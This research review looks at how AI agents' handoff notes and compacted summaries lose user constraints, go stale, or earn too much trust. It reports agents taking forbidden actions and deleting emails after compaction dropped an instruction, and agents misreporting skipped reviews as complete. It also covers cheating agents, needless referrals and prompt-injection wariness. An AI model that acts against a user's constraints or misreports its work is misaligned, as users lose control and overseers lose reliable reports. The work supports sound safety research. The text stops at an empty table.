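Showing the writer earlier lessons seems to do more damage than letting it rewrite them, although Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging step. In their results, forbidding rewriting gained 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier lessons from the writer gained another 20. An agent that reads an old lesson while writing a new one seems to interpret new evidence to fit the old lesson. This may also have happened in Liu's Relay, where each writer had an inherited note to interpret its one life by, and wrong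 facts survived more often than they were corrected.

Liu recommends saving the full record in a separate store and letting the writer of each new summary read it, which Liu says uses storage but no context. That is true for the summary's reader, but the writer has to read the record, and harnesses compact a session because it no longer fits in the context window. Eight short games fit easily in one window, but several days of coding may not. A writer could search the record or read it in parts, but Liu tested neither, and a writer that doesn't yet know which observations matter would struggle to search for them.

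### What theory predicts for chains of learners

Liu's Relay resembles what cognitive scientists call iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed learners that follow the rules of probability. Each learner starts with prior beliefs p(h) about which hypothesis h is true, sees data d from its predecessor, adopts a hypothesis with probability p(h | d), and produces data for the next learner. If the predecessors' hypotheses h′ are already distributed according to the prior, the next generation's are too:

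$$\sum_{h'} p(h') \sum_d p(d \mid h')\, p(h \mid d) = \sum_d p(d)\, p(h \mid d) = p(h)$$

In the long run, such a chain settles on this distribution. Its members' beliefs then reflect their initial assumptions, and what the first learner found out is lost.

Liu's players also see the world for themselves, so this result does not apply to them directly. Beppu and Griffiths (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, added observations of the world to the model. If learners pass on only examples of what they believe, and their successors can't distinguish these from real observations, the chain ends up no better than a single learner. If they pass on how plausible they find every hypothesis, knowledge accumulates. For observations d₁ and d₂ by successive learners,

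$$p(h \mid d_1, d_2) \propto p(d_2 \mid h)\, p(h \mid d_1)$$

The successor needs only the earlier learner's full beliefs, p(h | d₁), and can do without the observations behind them.

Real messages fall somewhere in between. In *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014), people sorted eight blocks into two categories. Each person saw a slightly unreliable machine test two, four or six of the blocks and received the previous person's sorting of all eight. The sorting did not show which answers came from a test and which were guesses. Accuracy improved over the early generations, but in most conditions the improvement was limited, as the researchers' model had predicted. Similarly, Sol's notes stopped gaining facts after the fifth life, although the average scores of Liu's chains kept rising to the end.

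Passing on very little information can be worse than passing on none. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, simulated learners that each made one observation and passed on a compressed belief. After 20 generations, chains that could pass on two or three bits did worse than chains that could pass on none, and chains needed about six bits to do better than a learner on its own. Above nine or ten bits, more capacity made almost no difference. The simulated learners had to accept whatever belief they received, including a confident wrong one. Every model scored higher in Relay than in Solo, so Liu's notes were well above the harmful range.

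The simulations also come with a theorem that puts an upper limit on how often a chain can find the truth. The limit depends on the smaller of two totals, the information learners pass on and the information their own observations add. Liu's chains had the same sequence of worlds to observe as the single agent, so, given the theorem, we would look for the loss in what the notes carried.

### Why people's chains did better

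*Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021) reports the human experiment on which Liu modelled the design. Ten chains of eight people played ten simple video games. Each person had two lives per game and then left a message for the next player, whose score partly determined the message writer's bonus. The first players completed almost 20 levels in total, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more. On most games, the average chain got as far as the average person who played alone with unlimited lives, and used roughly the same number of lives.

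Liu's chains fell behind single agents, but this doesn't show that people write better notes than models. The people in a chain replayed the same levels, so a message could include a solution to a particular level. They had two lives before writing, while Liu's agents had one, and their games probably revealed more in each life. Their messages also weren't limited to 300 characters, as the agents' were, and grew from a median of two sentences to six.

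The human players began with the inherited message in the text box and could edit it. This helped some chains recover after a poor player, because good advice stayed in the message. Editing alone doesn't seem to explain their success, since Liu's agents gained only 0.33 marks when asked to revise the old note. The comparison with lone players is also rough, because those players came from a separate experiment and restarted from the last level they had reached, while each person in a chain started from the first level.

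A later simulation of such chains, *Language and Experience* (2025), also found improvement over ten generations, with occasional setbacks in two of its ten games. In those two games, a message could accurately describe one working strategy but leave out the other, and this sometimes discouraged later players from exploring the other.

### Passing on what the writer can't explain

A writer that knew the limits of its understanding would have a reason to pass on observations as well as conclusions. Suppose, to invent an example in the world with the dials, that one player completes an operation with the dials at 1 and 3 while the lamps are dim and blinking. If its note contains only "set the dials to 1 and 3", the next player may fail and discard the advice. If the note also describes the lamps, the next player can compare them with its own and may notice that the correct settings depend on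 the lamps, even if the first player had not worked that out.

Under the earlier rule for what to include, an unexplained observation has a low *p*, because most details turn out not to matter, and a high *r*, because nobody can replay the life that produced it. A writer with room for 300 characters can keep very few such observations and has to guess which ones, a guess that would be much easier if it understood the rule behind them. This may be why asking for unexplained observations did not help in Liu's experiment. The notes in the difficult worlds were already mostly records of single games, but they may have recorded too few events or the wrong ones.

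The theory of iterated learning suggests passing on degrees of belief instead. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes an agent that stores several possible conclusions with a probability for each, and updates them as evidence arrives. On average it did better than established methods that store a single conclusion and tend to reinforce their own errors. But Bayesian learners can replace evidence with beliefs only because they have considered every hypothesis from the start. A player that has never thought of the lamps as instructions for the dials can't assign that idea a probability or list it as an open question. If the player writes down what it saw the lamps do, that observation can still help a reader who thinks of the idea later.

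Agents seem to keep their evidence when they have enough room. Zhang and colleagues let some agents choose between storing raw solutions and turning them into lessons. These agents mostly stored the raw solutions, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to write lessons every time. This suggests a useful preference, but the agents had separate space for up to 50 or 100 solutions and were not preparing for a reset.

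The evidence that sharing uncertainty helps is weaker for people. Tessler and colleagues found no clear benefit from sentences in which players admitted ignorance or described particular experiences, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit. Successful players also wrote fewer such sentences. A reader may learn more from an account of what happened when someone touched a purple block than from "I don't know what the purple blocks do."

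Agents with access to files have an option that Liu's players lacked, which is to save the observations separately and mention them in the note. For the web service, again with invented details, the writer could add:

> Cause unknown. Connections dropped at 14:05 and 14:35. Full logs in drops.log.

If the next instance sees connections drop at 15:05, it can look for something that runs every half hour.

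## Requirements and warnings that weaken in the note

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Do not deploy until the backup is confirmed." The agent opens the backup log and finds no success message at the end. Its context then runs low, and it leaves a note with the line "backup status unclear". The line is true, but it omits the requirement to confirm the backup before deploying, so the next instance could read it as only a remark about the backup.

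A reader with none of the original context could infer different things from the two versions:

| Question | "Do not deploy until the backup is confirmed" | "Backup status unclear" |
|---|---|---|
| May I deploy now? | Not without a confirmation | Nothing in the line forbids it |
| What has to happen first? | Someone or something must confirm the backup | Unknown, and the reader doesn't know there is a condition |
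| Has anyone checked the backup? | Unknown | Probably, without a clear result |
| Who can confirm it, and what can I do meanwhile? | Unknown | Unknown |

A reader of the vaguer line might still hesitate, because any instance of the model knows from its weights that deploying without a backup is risky. But it would be weighing a risk, which a deadline could outweigh, when the user had already made the decision. A note with both the rule and the finding needs only about 30 words:

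> Do not deploy yet. The user requires a confirmed backup first, and the backup log ends without a success message. Ask the user to check it. Meanwhile, finish the release notes.

### Blockers that turn into caveats

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested how requirements weaken, using invented office tasks such as sending a vendor summary outside a company before a security review has approved it. They call an unmet condition, such as the missing approval, a blocker. In each episode, a reviewer model read the full record and identified the blocker, a second model call wrote a handoff, and an executor chose an action from a short list. The executor saw the handoff and the goal but not the underlying policy.

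The reviewer correctly identified the blocker in all 1,296 episodes of the main experiment, and the handoff writer could read the review. So the writers had the information they needed, whereas Liu's writers often did not. A source record fixed the permissions before any handoff existed: the forbidden action, the condition that would lift the ban, who could approve the action, and a safe alternative. No approval arrived during an episode, so a blocker could weaken only in the handoff.

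In 336 control episodes, the handoff carried the blocker forward directly. The other handoffs altered it. In the table, a blocker counts as surviving if the handoff still made the action depend on resolving it.

| Handoff | Blockers that survived | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker passed on directly | 100% | 0% |
| Shortened, with the structure of the record kept | 72.2% | 0% |
| Fitted around a deadline | 65.8% | 28.3% |
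| Presented as part of a consensus | 65.0% | 25.0% |
| Set beside a similar past case or exception | 61.7% | 24.2% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 33.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly described as low-risk | 23.6% | 33.3% |
| Left for a later agent to resolve | 23.3% | 60.8% |
| Summarised over several steps | 2.8% | 31.9% |

In one case, the handoff called the missing security approval "a formality that will be completed after". The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and requested the send anyway.

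These rates don't show how often agents weaken requirements in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately introduced the deadlines, plans and precedents. They also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking, which made a weak note more dangerous. When they had it check for authorisation instead, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6% on one set of unchanged handoffs, so a safe outcome is poor evidence that the note was good. Across all conditions, including the controls, the share of weakened blockers ranged from 16% for Qwen3.5-397B to 70% for one version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

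Sun and colleagues also tried adding parts of the blocker back to degraded handoffs, with 64 episodes for each repair.

| Added to the handoff | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| The unmet condition | 73.4% |
| Who can approve the action | 21.9% |
| The safe alternative | 10.9% |
| An explicit stop | 0% |
| All four | 0% |

The note "Backup status unclear" is much like a handoff that gives only the unmet condition, and that kind of handoff hardly helped. Handoffs with an explicit instruction to stop worked perfectly, partly because the executor had instructions to stop for an explicit blocker.

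*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a study of privacy in handoffs between agents, found a similar gap between hints and instructions. GPT-5-mini revealed a private fact in 44 of 48 outputs when the fact came with no warning, and in 35 when the warning was "use discretion". The number fell to 6 with "please consider not disclosing", which is polite but says what not to do, and to 2 with a direct order.

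### Standing instructions that disappear

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "side constraints" for user instructions that apply to a whole session and limit how a task may be done without changing the task itself. In the paper's first experiment, an agent running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete. The user had told it, "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message then asked the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions.

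The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. After compaction, the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so the missing instruction doesn't fully explain the deletions. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

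For their main test, the researchers wrote 15 side constraints and added them, one at a time, to the first user message of long histories of chat, tool use and online research. A judge model checked whether each constraint was still in the compacted text. On average, 17% of the constraints remained. This average includes two methods that don't write summaries, one that keeps only the last five turns and one that deletes individual words, and both lost nearly all the constraints. Without those two methods, the average is about 23%.

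Results also varied widely around the averages. With one prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the constraints in research histories but 6.7% in chats. The researchers had built each chat history by joining many separate conversations, so a summariser might have treated an instruction from the first one as expired, even though the instruction began with "For the rest of this session". But no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that came from real GitHub issues.

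Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found milder losses in 44 real sessions between users and Claude Code. The next summary kept 81% of the 269 constraints users had given. It lost 6.2% of those describing a feature to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could change or do. An agent can often recover a feature requirement from the code it has written, but the code doesn't record a ban on deploying.

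These losses accumulate. In a benchmark where agents rebuild a program from scratch, the task prompt contains three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Under this prompt, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51, so the problem may shrink with better models. Both are older than the strongest models Liu tested.

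Losing a rule matters most when the agent reading the note has no other source for it. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, let a session run on, and then made a request that would break it. No model carried out the request while the rule was in its context, but after compaction the models did so in 30% of episodes. Chen had three models judge whether the rule had survived in the summaries from 81 episodes. The agents never broke the rule in the 18 episodes where it had survived, and broke it in 40% of the 63 where it had not. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders. It raised the rate by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not destroying a production database, presumably because the agent already has those norms in its weights.

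### Commitments that the writer takes for granted

One explanation for these losses is that the writer expects the reader to feel bound by the same requirements. An agent that has worked for hours under the rule about the backup may treat the rule as settled, so it records the unclear log, which is new, and sees no need to repeat the rule. This would be a narrower self-model error than the general assumption of shared memory. The writer would understand that facts disappear with its context but not that its commitments, which are text in the same context, disappear too. A broader error wouldn't fit the evidence, because a writer that expected its reader to remember everything would omit facts as readily as rules.

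The other explanation is that models keep events more readily than obligations when they summarise, whoever the reader is, which would be a competence limit. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that constraints are needed only to continue it *correctly*. For example, an agent can complete a deployment without knowing about the backup rule. In terms of the earlier rule for what to include, such a writer considers the work of rediscovering something but overlooks the harm of acting without it.

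The explanations make different predictions when the reader is clearly a different agent, because the writer has no reason to think that agent shares its commitments. In *Facts Without Rules*, agents in different roles passed handoffs to each other. The 36 scenarios contained facts that the next agent needed and limits on private information, such as "for the scheduler only". A judge scored how well the handoffs preserved each, from 0 (lost) to 1 (fully preserved).

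| Model | Limits, normal handoffs | Limits, 25 words at most | Facts, normal handoffs | Facts, 25 words at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

When space was short, the writers kept the facts but dropped the limits, even though they were writing for someone else. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since a note that leaves out a private detail doesn't need the limit on its use. When they had enough space, the writers kept most of the limits.

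The executor in Sun and colleagues' experiment was also a separate agent. In the inbox experiment, the compaction prompt described the reader as "another LLM" and included a heading for constraints, yet three-quarters of the summaries lost the user's instruction. Requirements can therefore weaken even when the writer isn't mistaken about its own memory, though such a mistake could make the loss worse when an agent writes for itself.

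The test suggested earlier would measure this by changing only what a compaction prompt calls the reader. The closest existing comparison changes the rest of the prompt too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write summaries with Anthropic's prompt, which calls the reader "you", and with the prompt from the inbox experiment, which says "another LLM". Switching to the "another LLM" prompt raised the share of constraints kept from 18.5% to 36.3% in tool-use histories and from 8.4% to 19.6% in research histories, but lowered it from 1.3% to zero in chats. The self-model explanation predicts the two gains, but that prompt's heading for constraints could also have produced them. When the researchers kept Anthropic's "you" and added a request to preserve every standing instruction, the share kept in chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8%.

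### A rule that has already lost its hold

Other results from the same study more directly support a competence limit. Retention reached about 90% in tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew longer. A longer history clearly makes a single sentence harder to find, but it would not obviously change the writer's beliefs about its reader.

The model also tended to neglect the constraints while they were still in its context. The researchers asked gpt-oss-120b to choose between an action that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it. It chose the obedient action 46.1% of the time when its tool-use history contained no constraint, 65.1% when the constraint was at the start of the history, and about 98% when the constraint came after a summary, just before the question. So the constraint had lost much of its effect before any compaction. This makes it less likely that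 the model leaves the constraint out of its notes because it is too aware of the rule to see a need to write it down.

It is less clear why facts survive so much better than rules. To test whether models treat rules as background, Wang, Goyal and colleagues relabelled the limits from "context" to "instructions", but the limits' survival scores changed by only about 0.07 in either direction. Agents may also have a reason to omit some rules. Salle and colleagues found that agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, and they point out that an agent in the middle of breaking a rule has little incentive to repeat it.

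Notes can also add restrictions and permissions that their sources don't support. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* reports that two small models added such restrictions to 1.2% and 2.4% of their summaries, and such permissions to 0.1% and 1.3%. One summary presented a colleague's approval as valid although the colleague had withdrawn it two steps after giving it. In two sets of repeated runs, replacing such false approvals with neutral text cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) found that stored claims often gain authority when the memory no longer shows who made them. A writer that trusted its reader to sense the existing rules would have no reason to invent new ones or revive an old approval, so these errors look more like carelessness about who has permitted what, though they are much rarer than lost constraints.

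A harness can protect requirements even when the reason they weaken is unknown. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and save any standing instruction to a separate list, which the harness attached to the summary. The list kept over 90% of the constraints in all three kinds of history. Chen's harness repeated the rule word for word after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. A saved rule still needs an up-to-date note beside it. If the user confirms the backup and the note omits this, the next instance will find "do not deploy until the backup is confirmed" on its list and wait for a confirmation the user has already given.

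## How later instances trust or doubt the notes

An instance that continues from a note has to decide which lines to act on and which to check first. Acting on a false line can break a working service, but checking every line uses up the time the note was meant to save. We need a standard for how much checking is right before we can call an instance too trusting or too suspicious.

### When a check is worth its cost

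Let *q* be the chance that a line is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of a check. A reader that acts without checking loses *q × L* on average. A reader that checks first pays *c* and, if the check is reliable, loses nothing more. It should check when

$$q \times L > c$$

Suppose a note claims that all tests passed, and *q* is the probability that the claim is false. Rerunning the tests takes 5 minutes, while changing the live service when the claim is false leads to 100 minutes of repairs. (These numbers are invented.) Rerunning the tests saves time on average if *q* is above 5/100, or 5%. At *q* = 20%, the reader would lose an average of 20 minutes by not checking, so the check saves 15. At *q* = 2%, the reader would lose an average of only 2 minutes, so the check wastes 3.

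How much a reader should trust a note also depends on what the reader is about to do. If a check takes 5 minutes and a mistake would take 10,000 minutes to repair, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 0.05%. If the reader is only drafting release notes and could correct an error in 4 minutes, the same check is never worthwhile because it takes longer than the correction.

Some checks miss errors, so a check that detects a wrong line with probability *d* is worth making only when *q × d × L > c*. Asking a model to reread a note, for example, takes little effort but may catch almost no errors.

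For claims of finished work, *q* can be far above 5%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents skipped some of the files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 54% of all runs (80% of those with skipped files), they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Even if the agents in the other 32% of runs all reported a complete review, 63% of the reports that admitted no gap would have been misleading (54 out of 86). At that rate, a 5-minute check is worthwhile whenever a false report would waste more than 8 minutes. These were review reports, not handoff notes, but a model that overstates its reviews may well overstate its progress in a note too.

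Later instances can also recheck notes too often. *ERRAND* (2026) compared policies for rechecking what an agent had stored about software tools that kept changing. A policy that weighed checks against the effort they took scored between 66.5% and 69.7%, depending on how fast the tools changed, while eager rechecking scored between 61.1% and 66.0%. A policy with fixed assumptions about how long facts last fell from 68.3% to 46.7% when the tools changed fastest. An instance with a bad estimate of *q* can therefore do worse than one that rechecks eagerly.

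### Notes that outlive the facts

A note can become false after it is saved. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that learned which tool worked for each kind of task, then changed which tool was right without telling the agent. After the change, the agent scored 0.21 if it kept all its old entries and 0.31 if it had no memory. It also scored 0.21 if it overwrote an entry only after a new success, because the old entry kept leading it to the wrong tool and prevented that success. It scored 0.95 if it withdrew entries after repeated failures.

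The paper also gives a condition under which old notes do more harm than good:

$$\xi \eta > b$$

Here ξ is the chance that the agent retrieves a stale entry, η is the chance that it follows the entry, and *b* is the benefit from entries that are still true. In this simulation, a fixed program chose the actions and no language model read the entries. The scores measure how much stale notes harm an agent that follows them, but not how readily a language model would follow them.

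Old notes can also remain useful after a large change to what they describe. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) tested agents on questions about a database that was reorganised partway through. Agents with notes from earlier sessions earned an average reward of 0.50 per question, compared with 0.22 for agents without notes. The average for agents with notes did not fall after the reorganisation, so much of what they had learned presumably still applied. Agents whose notes were refreshed by querying the database did a little better, at 0.57.

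In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) measured how often four small Qwen3 models follow outdated memory entries. In some scenarios, such as booking a user's usual airline, the outdated entry was the only relevant information in the prompt, and the models acted on it 92% to 100% of the time. This is hardly over-trust, because the models had no way to check the entry and no sign that it was out of date.

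In other scenarios, the prompt also contained the current value from an authoritative source, such as a calendar. The three larger models ignored a plain stale note, while the smallest followed it 19% of the time. But when the researchers made the stale note look newer than the calendar, at the strongest setting the largest model followed it every time and the smallest followed it 63% of the time. Hu and Ramachandran suggest that larger models may be easier to mislead in this way because they read dates more accurately.

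Preferring the newer of two records is usually sensible, so the fault here is in the misleading date. This could easily happen in a harness where the agent rewrites its note at every reset, because a fact it learned a week ago can end up in a file with today's date. A note should therefore give the time of each observation as well as the time of writing.

### Choosing what to check

The best evidence of over-trust in stronger models comes from an experiment that limited how much they could check. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line notes about a business and had them choose among five actions. The agents could look up the records behind only two of the notes. One note recorded that a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and banned using it again. In half of the episodes, a newer record had lifted this ban, and an agent that looked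 up the note saw both the original record and the newer one.

Agents looked up the current record in about one episode in five. When the prohibition was out of date, they followed it in 77.3% of episodes in the main run and 74.7% in a repeat. Across the two runs, they made the decision that fitted the current record in all 69 cases where they looked it up, and in 3 of the 231 where they didn't. So the agents could use the correction when they saw it, but they usually used their checks on other things.

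The confident wording seems to have discouraged checking. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning with neutral text, agents looked up the same note in 67% of episodes in the main run and 73% in the repeat. The number of checks mattered too:

| Checks allowed | Chance of checking the key note at random | Share of episodes in which agents checked it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 5% |
| 2 | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 50% | 42% |
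| 4 | 67% | 89% |

Agents chose the key note less often than chance when they had one to three checks, and more often than chance when they had four. They evidently gave it low priority but did not avoid it altogether.

This wasn't necessarily unreasonable, since the agents had no particular reason to think the prohibition had lapsed, and obeying an outdated prohibition may only mean missing an opportunity. Nakayashiki does not claim that their choices were irrational on average. But this note ruled out the most tempting action, so an error in it mattered more to the decision than an error in most of the other notes. Nakayashiki wrote the stale notes for the experiment, so the results can't show how common such notes are.

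In a similar set of notes with two checks allowed, Nakayashiki told agents to prefer notes that state a limit on one of the actions they are considering. This raised the number of decisions that fitted the current record from 16 to 150 out of 150. Adding the date of the latest record to every line didn't help, perhaps because a date shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters. The successful instruction directed agents to lines with a large *L*, and the outdated line happened to be one of them, so the instruction might work less well where the outdated line isn't a prohibition.

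Across 10 further models from 10 organisations, looking up the key note for the agent raised the share of decisions that fitted the current record from 37% to 99%. When left to find the note on their own, the models missed it in between 12% and 100% of episodes.

Models also struggle to recognise outdated facts when the new information is already in front of them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios about users' lives. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, then asks for a commuting plan. The user never says they have stopped cycling, so the model has to infer it. The best model gave an appropriate answer to only 55.2% of the questions. These memories describe users, not the agent's own work, but an agent's note can go out of date in the same indirect way, for instance when a colleague replaces a library that the note's instructions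 depend on. Missing such a connection reflects a limit in the reader's ability, whatever it believes about its memory.

### Errors that confirm themselves

An instance that reads a note wrongly saying a tool works will discover the mistake as soon as it tries the tool, but it may never try a tool that a note wrongly says is broken. *Belief Memory* gives the example of an agent that sees an online service time out a few times, perhaps because of a temporary limit on requests, and stores the conclusion that the service failed. Later instances avoid the service, so they never see the evidence that would correct the note.

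Recording dead ends, which an earlier section recommended, carries this risk. In the improved note about the configuration files, the line "Don't … add retries (no effect)" could lead every later instance to avoid retries, even after the cause of the dropped connections had changed. Under the checking rule, *L* includes all the future work lost by avoiding a good option, while *c* may be a single attempt lasting a few seconds, so an occasional attempt is worthwhile even if *q* is small. The writer can reduce the risk by recording when and under what conditions the attempt failed.

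The system in *Belief Memory* leaves room for such attempts by storing a probability for each conclusion. When new evidence of strength Δ supports a conclusion with probability *p*, the new probability is

$$p' = \min\big(1 - (1 - p)(1 - \Delta),\ 0.99\big)$$

With *p* = 0.6 and Δ = 0.5, for example, it rises to 0.8. The cap of 0.99 keeps the system from recording certainty. A reader that sees 0.8 instead of an unqualified statement can use that number as a rough estimate of *q* in the checking rule.

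When agents follow a wrong note, the error can spread. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that agents tend to imitate the experiences stored in their memory. When the researchers added errors to the initial memory of AgentDriver, a driving agent, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs, although the memory stayed fixed. If an agent also saves its own runs, a mistake can re-enter the memory as new experience. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that affects later behaviour from one whose effects then shape a new lesson, which can outlast the original note.

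In Liu's games, writers repeated wrong facts more often than they corrected them, perhaps because a player that accepts a wrong rule may never make the move that would disprove it.

Such errors can make having a memory worse than having none. *Useful memories become faulty*, the web page for Zhang and colleagues' study of revised lessons, reports that agents in ScienceWorld, a simulated science environment, improved over about the first 20 updates to their lessons. Their scores then declined until update 100 and eventually fell below those of agents without memory.

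### Progress mistaken for completion

In Anthropic's experiments with long-running coding agents, later sessions sometimes put too much trust in signs of earlier progress. After earlier sessions had built some of an application's features, a later session would see the progress and declare the job done, though the application was unfinished. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened.

The agent may have thought the half-built application was finished because it believed an overconfident progress note, but it could also have made this mistake from the files alone. The original request was short and didn't list what a finished product needed. Without such a list, an application with working features can look complete to anyone, including a new human engineer.

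The feature checklist that Anthropic has the first session write fills this gap. The checklist for the claude.ai clone had more than 200 features, all initially marked as failing, so a missing record counts as unfinished work. This gives the reader a standard to compare the files with, which would be useful whatever the reader believes about its own memory. It also lowers *c*, because the reader can test one feature at a time.

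False claims of completion can also start with the writer. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes cases in which an agent really did something but its report claimed a broader result, for example by treating a narrow test as proof that the whole task succeeded. The paper recommends that progress records store each result with its evidence and list pending checks separately. For the note about the tests, with invented details, this might look as follows:

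> 48 of 48 tests passed at 14:20. gateway.conf edited at 14:35; tests not rerun since. Full test run takes 5 minutes.

The reader can tell from the record that the result may be out of date and how much work it would take to check. The paper does not test whether such records lead to better decisions.

Several records can agree and still be wrong. Jarmak, a developer who runs teams of coding agents, describes such a case in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). A task list implied that earlier steps were complete, but the earlier attempt had changed nothing. The other records that seemed to confirm the list came from the same failed attempt, so their agreement "added no independent evidence". Under the checking rule, comparing them had a *d* close to zero. Jarmak recommends inspecting the code itself.

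### Doubting notes that are right

Researchers have studied needless distrust much less than over-trust. Several experiments show agents failing to use correct information from memory, but none clearly shows that doubt was the reason.

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) examined 55 episodes in which an agent had retrieved the correct, most recent value from its memory. The agent acted on the value in 30 episodes and ignored it in 25, or 45%. Even when the memory was a complete transcript, agents ignored up to half of the facts in episodes that involved several facts. The agents may have distrusted the facts, but they could as easily have overlooked them or failed to see that the facts applied.

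A similar doubt applies to *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to use tools whose names had been scrambled and sometimes changed. The model kept a table of what it believed each name did, which cut exact repeats of earlier calls from 38.2 to 24.6 on average. The table contained enough information to work out where to look after a change, but the model took the right next step in only 12.8% of its opportunities, compared with 10.9% for random choices. The model probably failed to work out what followed from the entries rather than distrusting them, since it relied on the table for facts it could look up directly.

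Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) comes closer to measuring distrust itself. An agent used a remembered record of each person's clearance to decide whether to grant a request for access, refuse it, or refer it to someone else. The record was correct, so a well-calibrated agent would have granted or refused the request without referring it. All five models did so when the record was a plain statement.

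When Kwon added that the record had never been verified, the share of requests that the models needlessly referred ranged from 0% for Qwen 2.5 to 74% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the prompt said that the record was unreliable and told the agent to refer any decision that depended on it, every model referred every request, which mainly shows that models follow instructions. Haiku's referrals in the first case may reflect distrust, but they weren't clearly needless, because wrongly granting access could do a lot of harm and the agent had no other source to consult.

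When Kwon gave the three models tested a reliable directory of clearances, they made no wrong grants and referred no decisions, even when the remembered record was false. This fits the checking rule. A model without a second source can only trust the note or refer the decision, so a warning makes it more cautious about true and false notes alike. If it can easily check the note against another source, it can tell whether the note is true.

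A reader might also mistake its own notes for an attack. Developers train models to be wary of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in web pages or files. A saved note is also text in a file, and it may contain commands such as "do not deploy yet". No one seems to have published measurements of how often agents reject their own notes for this reason, or redo work that a note correctly describes as verified. Coding agents damaged finished repairs in KC and Budathoki's experiment, but the clearest cases don't show distrust of notes, because those agents had only the files and no note.

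### The diary of Clive Wearing

The best-known example of a person disowning his own notes is Clive Wearing, a British conductor and musicologist. In 1985, a herpes infection damaged his brain. He could still play the piano and conduct, but he forgot new events within about half a minute.

Wearing kept a diary in which he wrote, sometimes every few minutes, that he had just woken up for the first time, and then crossed out earlier entries that made the same claim. In his 2007 essay *The Abyss*, the neurologist Oliver Sacks quotes an entry in which Wearing says he awoke for the first time at 9:40 p.m., "despite my previous claims". Wearing later crossed out that entry too. He recognised the handwriting as his own but would not accept that he had been conscious when he wrote it.

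Wearing distrusted his diary because he had a false picture of himself. He remembered nothing before the present moment, concluded that he had only just become conscious, and rejected the evidence in the diary. An agent would make a similar mistake if it reasoned that nobody could have run the tests because it didn't remember running them. Wearing's case also shows that someone can recognise the author of a note and still not trust it.

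The comparison with Wearing fails in several ways. Wearing felt overwhelmingly that he had just woken up, which contradicted his diary. A fresh instance has no such evidence against its note, and the agent that Waites questioned described its summary correctly even though it denied having undergone compaction. Wearing also forgot any explanation of his condition almost at once, while an agent can keep an explanation in its context for the whole session, and one added line was enough to correct Waites's agent.

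The diary was also a poor tool because it mostly repeated that he was awake, which a later reader could neither act on nor check. Other people with severe amnesia have learned to organise their days with notebooks, so memory loss alone doesn't make people reject their notes. An agent's handoff note is usually closer to those notebooks, because it refers to files and tests that the reader can inspect.

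### Does it matter who wrote the note?

A later instance might trust a note too much because it takes the note for its own memory and sees no need to check it. It might also just tend to defer to whatever is in its context. If the first explanation is right, a note should influence the instance more when the instance believes it wrote the note, whereas if the second is right, the note's author should matter little.

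Kwon's experiment also varied the stated source of a note while keeping its claim the same. The note falsely said that a person called Alice had administrator clearance. The table shows the share of requests that each model wrongly granted. The most common figure, 81%, was the highest possible given the mix of requests.

| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
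|---|---|---|---|---|---|
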